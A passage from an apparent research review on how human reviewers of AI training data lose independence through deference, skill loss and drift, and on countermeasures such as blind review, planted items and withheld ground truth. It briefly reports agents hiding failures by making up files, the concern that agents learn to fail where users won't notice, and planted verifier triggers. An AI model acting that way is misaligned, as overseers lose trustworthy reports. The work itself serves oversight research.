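In a later round, the accuracy of unaided raters from the same pool had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, probably through practice, though weaker raters may also have dropped out. The evidence no longer helped raters, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. As raters become more skilled, then, they have more accuracy to lose from help that includes a verdict.

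Medicine also has clear successes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI assistance multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 2.5. Pathologists did worse with the AI in only 0.6% of observations and clearly adopted an AI error in only 0.2%. Such low rates depend partly on how often the AI is wrong, because pathologists can only adopt errors that it makes.

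*Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial with 795 patients. Doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and in 46.6% when they didn't. The gain was clear for experts but not for less experienced doctors, the reverse of the Norwegian pattern. Like the lung trial, this trial measured performance with the AI switched on, so a doctor could perform well while losing unaided skill.

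Trials of doctors using language models have had mixed results. According to *AI Consilium*, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI did improve diagnoses, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors working with the AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone. If the same were true of reviewers who check training data, their approval would add little information to the model's output.

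Some projects hold back the model's answer until people have given theirs. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled short texts in several languages for what they revealed about the speaker, and saw a language model's labels only after making their own first judgements. The model's labels included some that people had overlooked, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian speaker who complained that a dish didn't look vegetarian. The project didn't compare this with showing the model's labels first, so it's unclear how much deference the delay prevented.

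## What deference and skill loss do to the protection

The studies of human reviewers don't show how much protection a weakened reviewer still provides, but the formulas for filtered training can give a rough idea. The calculations below illustrate this with invented numbers.

### Accepting items unread

Suppose a reviewer accepts a share d of the items without reading them and judges the rest as accurately as before. The unread items are all accepted, right or wrong, so the true-acceptance rate rises from φ to d + (1 − d)φ and the false-acceptance rate from ψ to d + (1 − d)ψ. The table shows the effect on a reviewer who starts with a φ of 0.9 and a ψ of 0.2 and checks a generator that is wrong 30% of the time.

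| Share accepted unread (d) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ψ | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Breakdown point (p*) | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 9% | 16% | 21% | 26% | 30% |
| Youden's index (φ − ψ) | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The breakdown point never drops below 0.5, so this generator's error rate stays below it even if the reviewer reads nothing. The damage is gradual, with more and more wrong answers in the training data. But if a generator is wrong 60% of the time, wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the training data once the reviewer skips about 55% of the items. In a two-class problem with plenty of data, the new model then fails completely.

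Deference multiplies Youden's index by 1 − d, which makes it smaller but never negative. In reinforcement learning, a reviewer who skips items at random therefore slows learning without reversing it, and learning stops only if the reviewer skips every item.

Accepting items unread does the most harm when the reviewer is otherwise careful. A reviewer who accepts 95% of correct answers and only 2% of wrong ones (φ = 0.95, ψ = 0.02) would cut the share of wrong answers from 30% to 0.9% by reading every item. If this reviewer accepts a tenth of the items unread, the share is 5.0%, more than five times as high. For the reviewer in the table, accepting a tenth unread raises the share from 8.7% to 11.7%. A developer who pays extra for excellent reviewers gets little for the money unless they read nearly everything.

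Deference can also make the generator appear to improve. When the reviewer in the table starts accepting half the items without checking them, the overall acceptance rate rises from 69% to 84.5%. A developer who assumed the reviewer hadn't changed would conclude that the generator's error rate had fallen from 30% to about 8%, when it was still 30%.

### Losing the ability to judge

Suppose a reviewer who has lost skill still reads every item but can no longer judge half of them, and accepts or rejects those by tossing a coin. Then φ falls to 0.70 and ψ rises to 0.35. Youden's index is 0.35, the same as for the reviewer who skips half the items, but the breakdown point is slightly higher (0.67 instead of 0.61) and 18% of the accepted answers are wrong instead of 21%. The acceptance rate falls from 69% to about 60%, whereas skipping items raises it, because the reviewer now rejects many correct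 answers.

Skill loss is much less dangerous if the reviewer rejects every item they can't judge instead of guessing. Rejecting those items would halve both φ and ψ and leave the breakdown point at 0.82, though the generator would have to write twice as many answers. This only works if the reviewer can tell which items they can't judge, and it would reduce variety if those items are mostly the hard ones.

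Deference and skill loss often occur together, because people who rely on a tool get less practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. Staff lose skill without practice, and practice costs money. The organisation anticipates this and chooses the cheapest combination of practice, training and errors. The table gives the results for the least and most informative of three checkers. The breakdown points are converted from the paper's detection rates, using the 5% false-alarm rate in its example (a φ of 0.95).

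| | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Breakdown point while it works | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Breakdown point when it first fails | 0.79 | 0.55 |

With the best checker, human skill adds so little on a normal day that the organisation stops paying for routine practice. When the checker fails, the organisation's staff catch hardly more errors than people untrained for the task, who would catch about 13%. This happens in the model without anyone being careless or lazy. The staff recover fairly quickly once they resume training, and after ten periods the gap between the two organisations is only 6 percentage points.

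These results come from a simulation, and Gan and Gan don't model how an AI system is retrained. A developer would also have to notice that the checker had failed. With training data, the checker is more likely to fail without anyone noticing, as the generator starts to make a new kind of mistake that the checker wasn't built to find.

The example suggests that the weakened staff can catch more errors by accepting more false alarms, which do little harm to a training pipeline. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% lets them catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%, and it raises the breakdown point from 0.55 to 0.62.

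### Deferring to the wrong answers

Reviewers are probably more likely to approve an answer without checking it when it looks polished than when it looks odd. Whether this helps or hurts depends on how well polish predicts correctness.

Suppose again that the generator writes 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong, and that the reviewer accepts 500 of the answers unread. The reviewer judges the other 500 with a φ of 0.9 and a ψ of 0.2. The table covers different numbers of wrong answers among the 500 unread ones.

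| Wrong answers among the 500 unread | 50 | 150 | 240 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 13% | 21% | 28% | 32% |
| Youden's index | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.10 | −0.07 |

In the first case, the reviewer trusts the generator mainly when it is right, so skipping half the work does little harm. Jain and colleagues' best fact-checking system worked roughly this way, with people handling only the sentences the AI was unsure about. In the last case, every wrong answer is polished enough that the reviewer accepts it without reading it. The reviewer then rejects only correct answers, and the data would be better without any review. Youden's index is negative, so reinforcement learning would make the model worse.

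The harm is harder to notice in the case with 240 wrong answers, because review helps at first. If each new model reproduces the mix of answers it trained on and the reviewer keeps the same habits, the share of wrong answers falls from 30% to 28% after one round. But the reviewer passes every polished answer and rejects 10% of even the correct plain ones, so polished answers gradually take over. The share of wrong answers is back above 30% by the fourth round and reaches 37% by the tenth. In the long run it approaches 48%, the error rate among polished answers.

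The reviewer also skips more answers over time, from half at the start to about three quarters after ten rounds, even though their standards for what to skip don't change. This skipping is the human counterpart of the word triggers that Egashira and colleagues planted in their verifier.

### A reviewer who drifts towards the model

A person who reads a model's answers all day may come to share the views in them. The discussion so far has assumed that reviewers keep their own idea of what is correct, even when they fail to apply it. Yi and colleagues also assume this in their proof that a model converges to the verifier's centre.

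Let m be the model's position and r the reviewer's, each a single number. In every round, the model moves a fraction a of the way towards the reviewer, and the reviewer moves a fraction g of the way towards the model:

new m = m + a(r − m)

new r = r + g(m − r).

The gap between them shrinks by a factor of 1 − a − g per round. To find where they meet, consider the quantity g·m + a·r. The model's move changes it by ga(r − m), and the reviewer's move changes it by the same amount with the opposite sign, so it never changes. When the gap has closed and both are at the same point, that point must be

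(g·m + a·r) / (g + a),

where m and r are the starting positions.

Suppose the truth is 0, the reviewer starts at 0, and the model starts at 1. In each round, the model moves 20% of the way towards the reviewer, and the reviewer moves 5% of the way towards the model.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Reviewer | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
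| Model, if the reviewer stayed at 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The early rounds look almost the same with either kind of reviewer. In the long run, though, a fifth of the model's original error becomes permanent, and a reviewer who was right at the start ends up making the same error. The end point depends only on the ratio of the speeds at which the model and the reviewer move toward each other. If both moved at 5% per round, they would meet halfway, at 0.5.

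The model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces to the same two equations when it includes only one person. In the full version, many people learn from one another and from an AI that trains on their beliefs. Members of the majority group mostly listen to each other, so their views already count for too much. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI updates slowly enough, some ways of weighting its training data improve learning across the full range of social networks and usage patterns they consider, but if it updates too quickly, practically none do.

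This seems to contradict the example with one reviewer, where a faster AI ends up closer to the truth. The results differ because the lone reviewer starts out right, so the AI should learn from them before they drift. In the larger model, the AI starts with no knowledge of its own and people's shared beliefs are already skewed, so rapid updating feeds the same distortion back to them.

### Why agreement stops being evidence

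The truth doesn't appear in either equation, so the model and reviewer close a quarter of the gap between them each round wherever the truth is. After ten rounds they are only 0.06 apart. The reviewer would then accept nearly everything the model writes, and the model would score very well against the reviewer's labels. Both results would be just as good if the pair had settled on the truth.

Schroeder and colleagues saw one step of this process when GPT-4 scored far better against labels it had influenced. Adding more reviewers doesn't help if they have all worked with the same model.

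Random error makes a reviewer's drift more harmful. Suppose that each new model misses its target by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, because its training set is finite. If the reviewer's position is fixed, the model's position varies around the truth with a standard deviation of about 0.17. A reviewer who drifts follows each random error part of the way, and nothing pulls the pair back. Their shared position takes a random step of about 0.02 in each round. After 100 rounds the pair has typically moved about 0.2, and after 2,500 rounds about 1, which is as large as the model's original error. The model and reviewer typically stay within about 0.15 of each other, so their disagreement does not reveal the drift.

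The outcome changes if the reviewer also moves 1% of the way towards the truth in each round, perhaps because they sometimes look up an answer or see how a prediction turned out. Without random error, the model and the reviewer can then settle only at the truth. They return to it slowly, taking almost 90 rounds to halve the remaining error, or about 18 if the reviewer moves 5% of the way in each round.

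Fresh evidence may not be enough if people and models overrate each other's confidence. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), one model and N − 1 users all try to estimate an unknown quantity. Users take a new measurement at every step, so information about the truth never stops arriving. The model combines the users' beliefs, the users then take in the model's belief, and each side treats the other's report as independent evidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone converges to the truth if

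(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1,

where λ₁ is the model's trust in each user and λ₂ is each user's trust in the model. Above 1, they never do.

Following a gain in confidence around the loop explains the condition. When one user becomes slightly surer of something, the model takes up a fraction λ₁ of that gain and passes a fraction λ₂ of what it took up to each of the N − 1 users. The model then adds their beliefs together, so each trip around the loop multiplies the gain by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this number is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady pace, so the group's early error soon outweighs every later measurement.

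With 100 users, trust slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough. With a single reviewer and a model, the product of the two trust values would have to be above 1, so at least one of them would have to give the other's judgement more weight than its own. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger, so the condition doesn't automatically hold for a model with millions of users.

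Their evidence from outside the mathematics is suggestive at best. They simulated 100 people with a small language model, told them how far to trust a central authority, and watched their opinions converge. That isn't surprising, since the simulated people were instructed to trust the authority. They also analysed real chat logs and found sudden, lasting drops in the variety of ideas in users' messages after new versions of GPT came out, though in some cases variety increased over time. This analysis measured variety rather than accuracy, so it can't show that users came to believe anything false.

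### Approvals as a training signal

Mitchell and colleagues make a related argument about AI agents. When an agent asks its user to approve a plan, the developer can record the approval as a sign of success. An alert user studies the plan and may refuse it, but one who is tired or has lost track of what the agent is doing approves anything that reads well. If the developer then trains on these approvals, the agent learns to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review even harder, so later approvals are less reliable evidence of success.

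This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval instead of the careful checking that approval is supposed to represent. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that an agent could learn which kinds of failure its user tends to miss and fail only in those ways. They cite research in which agents hid failures, for example by making up files.

The calculation with polished answers is a simple numerical version of this argument. It requires weaker assumptions than Mitchell and colleagues make, because its reviewer never gets tired or loses skill. A fixed habit of skipping polished answers was enough to raise the error rate. If the habit also grew stronger with use, the error rate would rise faster.

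Their position paper calls the loop a potential one. It offers evidence for several links, including that people prefer agreeable models and that users stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval, but it doesn't document a product in which worse approvals led to a worse model. The argument also depends on how much weight developers give to approvals. A user who approves an agent's plan usually wants to get on with their work, so a sensible developer would trust that approval less than a paid rater's verdict or a test result.

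Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers are moving from human feedback towards AI feedback, which they see as another reason to doubt that people will correct the models' mistakes. This shift would also weaken the loop they describe, because approvals from tired reviewers would count for less.

### Models of people and AI together

The share of items a reviewer skips is unlikely to stay constant. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), as in the models by Krakauer and by Park and colleagues, skill and reliance affect each other. People hand over more work when the AI does better than they do, and less when it does worse. If the share of delegated work is fixed, skill settles at a single level. If people adjust it, the two stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation.

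Whether a person becomes fully dependent on the AI depends on their initial skill and how much they delegate at the start. With an AI at half of the maximum skill and the paper's other default settings, a person who is exactly as skilled as the AI and delegates a third of their work is at the balance point. If they delegate slightly more or are slightly less skilled, they slide towards full dependence. A better AI makes this outcome more likely and prolongs the period in which using it appears beneficial. Even a person who is better than the AI can lose their skill if they start out delegating heavily enough. Full dependence corresponds to a d of 1 in the first table, where review no longer gives any protection.

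Huang and Vishnoi keep the AI's quality fixed, whereas Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, consider what happens to the knowledge that AI systems draw on. People who work something out for themselves learn about their own situation and also add a little to the stock of shared knowledge. Accurate personal advice from an AI makes that effort less worthwhile, so people add less. Each person's choice is reasonable, but the stock can fall to nothing if the advice is accurate enough. Part of it survives if AI can produce some new knowledge by itself. In a self-consuming loop, a shrinking stock would leave human reviewers with less new information to pass on to the generator.

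Two other models include retraining, but neither makes people worse at checking as their skill declines. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) tracks human skill, model skill, the number of questions people ask the model, and the size and quality of an online archive from which both people and models learn. In the worst case, AI writes most of the new material, people learn mainly from AI, and human skill, model skill and archive quality all decline together. A stricter admission rule for AI content appears to prevent this, but the run with that rule also has five times as much human input as the worst case and less AI input, so the rule may not account for all of the improvement. The rule also depends only on how accurate the AI content is, so moderators in this model spot errors just as well after their skill has collapsed as they did before.

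The same gap affects their treatment of human feedback. In one run with a lot of feedback, the model keeps improving while the archive gets worse and human skill stagnates. But in these equations, the more questions people ask, the more their feedback improves the model, regardless of their skill, and less skilled people ask more questions. Losing skill therefore increases the supply of useful feedback, the opposite of what Mitchell and colleagues fear. In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026), people's skill depends on how much thinking they hand over to AI. That amount is fixed, so changes in the model's quality don't affect the people. Wu and colleagues describe their equations as conceptual and don't fit them to data.

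All of these models can produce a collapse, partly because of how they are built. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) presents irreversible decline caused by AI as a hypothesis, and notes that existing studies mostly cover short periods and specific tasks.

### Has anyone run the whole loop?

A complete experiment would retrain a model on the output that people accept, have the same people review the new output, and repeat this for enough rounds for their judgement to change. It would also test their unaided accuracy along the way. No published experiment seems to do all of this, though several have covered parts of the loop.

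*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in which interacting with a biased AI made people's own judgements more biased. The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with one another. This is good evidence that a reviewer's standard can move towards a model's, making g greater than zero in the two equations. Qiu and colleagues, who cite the study, say that existing work of this type mainly examines AI's influence on people and leaves out people's influence on AI.

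In *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), 20 participants changed a language model's behaviour over several rounds by rewriting its instructions, not by retraining it. They had the model label the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale, looked at the labels and revised the instructions, without any correct answers to compare against. After at least four rounds, only 9 of the 20 had made the labels more accurate. He and colleagues measured accuracy against labels that each participant wrote at the end of the session, after looking at the model's labels throughout. If that pulled the participants' own judgements towards the model, the true results were even weaker.

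Other studies use models or simulated people in place of real people. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) reports two rounds in which models that review scientific papers were trained on reviews written by models. Their ratings bunched together, and their comments on the same paper became more alike. A model that had already trained on synthetic reviews was also more susceptible to them when it encountered them again. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) uses simulated people who repeat a model's claims without adding evidence, and who do so more often when the model sounds confident. Models trained to take account of where a report came from drifted much less over three rounds. But a formula set how much the simulated people trusted the model, so the test can't show how quickly real people's trust builds up.

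The missing experiment would have to be large, because gradual skill loss is hard to detect. Gan and Gan calculate how precisely a test with 100 wrong items and 100 correct ones can measure a reviewer's ability. In their example, the test could show whether a team was far below the skill needed to catch 90% of errors, but it couldn't detect the drop after one period without practice, when the team would lose about 15% of its trained skill.

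## How to keep verification independent of the model

A developer can guard against drift without knowing how fast it happens. The main methods are to control what reviewers see before they judge, and to test them on items with known answers. Much of the evidence comes from breast screening and airport security, where organisations have long checked reviewers' work.

### Judging before seeing the model's verdict

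Reviewers can check some tasks without seeing the model's answer. For example, an annotator can label a tweet from scratch, and a program can then compare that label with the model's. With an essay, the reviewer has to read what the model wrote, so the developer can hide only other verdicts on it, such as a model judge's. Hiding those verdicts prevents the reviewer from deferring to the judge, but a persuasive essay that is wrong can still convince the reviewer.

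*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a blind review system at Meta. The system assesses AI agents that answer customers for businesses rather than filtering training data, but the checking problem is much the same. A model judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. The label is final if they agree. Otherwise, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, and decides. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions.

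To see how much hiding the judge's verdict from reviewers matters, suppose that 30% of answers are wrong, that the judge and both reviewers each accept 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and that their mistakes are independent. In the last column, the first reviewer instead sees the judge's verdict and copies it half the time.

| | One reviewer | Blind review with escalation | Escalation with copying |
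|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| ψ | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 8.7% | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Items that need a third opinion | – | 22% | 11% |

Copying eliminates about half of the improvement in ψ. It also halves the number of disagreements, so a manager who saw disagreements only as a drawback would think the process had improved. Even with blind review, escalation can't catch a wrong answer that the judge and the first reviewer both accept.

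Breast screening shows how real reviewers behave, because two people often read each scan. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed the records of 1.12 million women in England in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*. When the first reader wanted to call a woman back for tests, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time if that decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. The comparison wasn't randomised, so differences between screening centres may explain part of the gap. Hiding the decision had no clear effect on the number of cancers found. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch programme without escalation, where double reading caught 83% of cancers when it was blind and 76% when it was open. Blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

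Mammogram readers seem to defer most to colleagues they consider better than themselves. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) studied a Scottish service where the second reader could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves. A reviewer who considers the model more expert than themselves may well defer to it too.

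A second blind reader takes time and adds false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that, among 99,013 women, second readers found 82 more cancers but caused 530 more false alarms. False alarms matter less in a training pipeline than in cancer screening.

In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about 50% longer to label texts when they couldn't see the model's labels, and the extra time may be hard to justify. Agreement fell only slightly, so the team went back to showing the labels. But agreement is a poor reason for that choice, because Schroeder and colleagues found that showing suggestions raises agreement by itself.

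Blinding can also fail by accident. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a programme whose list of unread scans showed whether the AI had classified each one as normal. Some radiologists read the "normal" scans with the AI software and then switched to other software for the rest, so the researchers had to change their analysis.

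### Committing to an answer first

Some interfaces make reviewers record their own answer before showing them the model's, then let them revise. This is meant to keep ψ low when the model is wrong without losing the model's help when it is right.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 240 trainee teachers. Two of the three groups judged 12 classroom scenarios with AI advice, half of it misleading, and one of these two groups answered before seeing the advice. When the advice was misleading, that group had 1.9 times the other's odds of a correct final answer and 0.4 times the odds of copying the advice completely. When the advice was good, the group that answered first did slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance.

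Experts who record their own answer before seeing the AI's may hardly use its advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine 40 X-rays. Those who saw the AI's findings from the start confirmed 71% of them, compared with 65% for those who answered first. Answering first took no extra time, but those radiologists changed their minds in only 5% of disagreements, although the AI was more accurate than they were.

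Unsure reviewers, by contrast, tend to defer to the AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 206 cases in which people's first answers differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least confident and 35.9% when they had been most confident. Having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's therefore offers little protection on hard items, where they are more likely to be unsure.

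If the model is usually right, reviewers can be less accurate when they commit to an answer before seeing the model's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Overall scores were similar (85% and 82%), but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps. The trial also showed that the doctor and the AI must each answer before seeing the other's opinion if the two opinions are to be independent. When doctors answered first, the AI received their answers along with the case. It had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them, but the transcripts suggest it didn't.

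Other interface measures have had mixed results. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites some studies in which forcing people to think first made them defer more to the AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several of these designs on AI-written plans and found few clear differences in how often people missed errors. Pay may also help. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that a redesigned reward scheme reduced overreliance among 180 participants. However, the accuracy bonus that Beck and colleagues offered made no meaningful difference.

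For training data, the developer can save both answers. The first is an independent label, and the difference between the two measures deference with no extra work.

### Planted items

A developer can measure ψ directly by slipping wrong answers into a reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer accepts. The developer must remove these answers before training. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes such tests for people who work with AI advice, including healthcare professionals.

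Airports have used the method for years. Their software projects images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, 2025). Screeners who found more of the planted images also found more of the real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. But the screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images, so the planted images overstated how well they detected real threats.

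Suppose that a reviewer once accepted 20% of wrong answers, and the developer wants to know whether the rate has risen to 40%. The number of planted wrong answers needed is roughly

n = (z · [√(ψ₀(1 − ψ₀)) + √(ψ₁(1 − ψ₁))] / (ψ₁ − ψ₀))²,

where ψ₀ is the old rate, ψ₁ is the new one, and z is 1.645 if the developer tolerates a 5% chance of error in each direction. Here n is (1.645 × 0.89 / 0.2)², or about 54.

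In practice, the developer could plant 50 wrong answers and investigate if the reviewer accepts 15 or more. A reviewer with a ψ of 0.2 would accept about 10 and reach 15 only 6% of the time. One with a ψ of 0.4 would accept about 20 and stay below 15 only 5% of the time. Smaller changes take many more items:

| Change in ψ | Planted wrong answers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.40 | about 54 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | about 200 |
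| 0.20 to 0.25 | about 750 |
| 0.02 to 0.12 | about 60 |

The last row describes the careful reviewer from the earlier example, who starts to accept a tenth of the items unread. The figures in every row hold only if the developer knows the old rate exactly. If the old rate is also an estimate from planted items, distinguishing a rate of 0.2 from one of 0.4 takes about 108 items in each period.

The airport planted images in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a reviewer would see 50 planted answers among about 1,700 items. If the developer repeated the test every month, a reviewer whose ψ stayed at 0.2 would have about an even chance of setting off at least one false alarm in a year, so the developer should repeat the test after an alarm before drawing conclusions about the reviewer.

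Ranking individual reviewers takes more items than detecting a large change, because reviewers may differ only slightly. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, with a reliability of 0.7 on a scale where 1 means no measurement error. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for decisions such as compulsory retraining. On average over the four years, reaching 0.8 took 214 images and reaching 0.9 took 481.

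The developer should plant correct answers as well as wrong ones. The airport's score counted only the threats that screeners found, so someone who flagged every bag would have scored 100%. Planted correct answers measure φ, the share of correct answers that verifiers accept. Deference to the model raises φ, and skill loss usually lowers it.

The biggest weakness is that reviewers may recognise the planted items. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. If a reviewer with a ψ of 0.4 recognised a third of the planted answers and rejected all of those, the measured rate would be only 0.27. The 50-item test would then raise the alarm about a third of the time, instead of 95% of the time.

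Real generator mistakes confirmed by experts should be harder to recognise than invented ones. The developer would have to keep replacing these real mistakes, because a stronger generator makes subtler ones. Buser and colleagues likewise advise airports to replace the easiest images once screeners find nearly 90% of them.

### Ground truth that stays outside the loop

Planted items can't reveal a mistake the reviewer shares with whoever wrote the answer key. To check the verifier's centre, a developer needs answers from outside the loop, such as measurements or later events. Cooper and colleagues, for example, could check readers' decisions against biopsies and against cancers that appeared within three years of screening.

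The developer has to withhold these answers from the generator, which could memorise them, and from the verifier, which could learn to match them. The set can be fairly small. In the earlier Gaussian example, about 120 withheld real values would be enough to detect the shift of 0.3 that the biased verifier caused, with a 5% chance of missing the shift and a 5% chance of detecting one that isn't there.

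Meta's system shows why an outside check is worthwhile. The judge had been in use for over a year, and its component scores all looked acceptable. But when Luo and Gao compared its verdicts with those of independent auditors, Youden's index for detecting failures caused by the agent's own limits was −0.022, no better than chance. The index rose to 0.22, 0.33 and 0.55 in three later audits. The company changed its guidelines, judges and reviewer training over the same period, so it isn't clear which change helped. As with the error estimate that misled Rajput and colleagues, nobody could have found the problem from the judge's verdicts alone.

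The audit later stopped working for human reviewers because their labels came to match the auditors' on every measure. Luo and Gao call the reviewers' accuracy at that point "unmeasurable rather than perfect". Perfect agreement could mean either that the reviewers had become excellent or that the two sets of labels were no longer independent.

### Practice without the model

Regular unaided work should protect both φ and ψ by keeping reviewers' skills up. No published trial seems to have tested how much unaided work is enough for people who check AI output. England's breast screening programme requires readers to examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, but Cooper and colleagues did not test whether that number preserves skill. Gan and Gan's model predicts that practice helps, but it already assumes that skill depends on practice.

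Reviewers can practise labelling without the model's help in little extra time. If unaided labelling takes 50% longer, doing a tenth of the work that way adds 5% to the total time. It also provides blind labels for measuring how much reviewers defer to the model.

Feedback may make practice more useful. Airport screeners learn immediately whether they have found a planted item, and their detection rate rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues can't tell how much of the rise came from better skills, since the screeners may also have become familiar with the images.

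### Reviewers who make different mistakes

Two verifiers give the most protection when they miss different errors. Suppose a person and a model judge each accept 20% of wrong answers, and an answer needs approval from both. The share of wrong answers that pass, ψ, falls to 4% if their mistakes are independent but stays at 20% if they accept the same wrong answers. A developer can measure this overlap by giving both the same planted wrong answers and counting how many both accept.

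At Meta, human reviewers and the judge together were more accurate than either alone at determining whether an agent had completed the customer's task. For one agent, the judge alone was 75.6% accurate, reviewers alone were 67.9% accurate, and the two together were 82.1% accurate. For another, the judge and the reviewers were each 75.0% accurate alone and 81.7% accurate together. Luo and Gao report no margins of error, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

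People may also find a machine's mistakes easier to overrule than a colleague's. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers of mammograms had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong opinion when it came from an AI rather than a person. The study had only four second readers, so the result may not generalize.

Another option is to give people a different task from the model's. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. When people saw the model's answers, they did much better than they did unaided on questions the model had got right, but no better on those it had got wrong. Answering smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answers kept people from deferring to it, but their accuracy stayed close to the unaided level on both kinds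 of question.

### A protected store of older human data

Data that people wrote and labelled before they worked with a model can't have drifted towards it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend treating good human-reviewed collections as "strategic safety assets". These collections protect the verifier's centre and preserve rare cases it might otherwise reject.

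The developer can use part of the store of real data for training, an approach supported by experiments that accumulated real data. The developer should keep the rest for testing only, and record when each label was made and whether the annotator could see a model's suggestion. To check whether reviewers have drifted, the developer could give them items they labelled years ago. If their new labels differ from their old ones and are closer to the model's answers, the reviewers have probably drifted.

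Old data are cheap to store, but they go out of date. They contain nothing about a new programming language or a recent law, and they preserve the mistakes of the people who labelled them. A developer would have to keep paying people to add new labels without using the model, which costs more than storage.

### Tasks without a right answer

Planted errors and withheld answers only work if somebody knows the right answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts independently classified how AI models respond when users disagree with them. Their agreement on the main label was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model judge agreed with one of the experts at 0.52. When experts differ this much, what looks like a reviewer's error may be a reasonable difference of opinion.

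One solution is to collect many independent opinions. Fogliato and colleagues used X-rays that 10 to 13 radiologists had labelled separately, and counted a finding as present if at least half reported it. This reduces the influence of any one person's mistakes, but it takes at least ten times as much labelling and can't remove a mistake that most experts share.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem in scientific publishing. Reviewers can check whether a paper reports its methods completely, but nobody can verify its future importance when the decision is made. The paper proposes that an independent person check whether each important judgement is clear and supported by evidence. This would catch careless reviews, but a well-argued judgement can still be wrong. People can produce reasons easily, as the raters who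 defended choices they had never made show.

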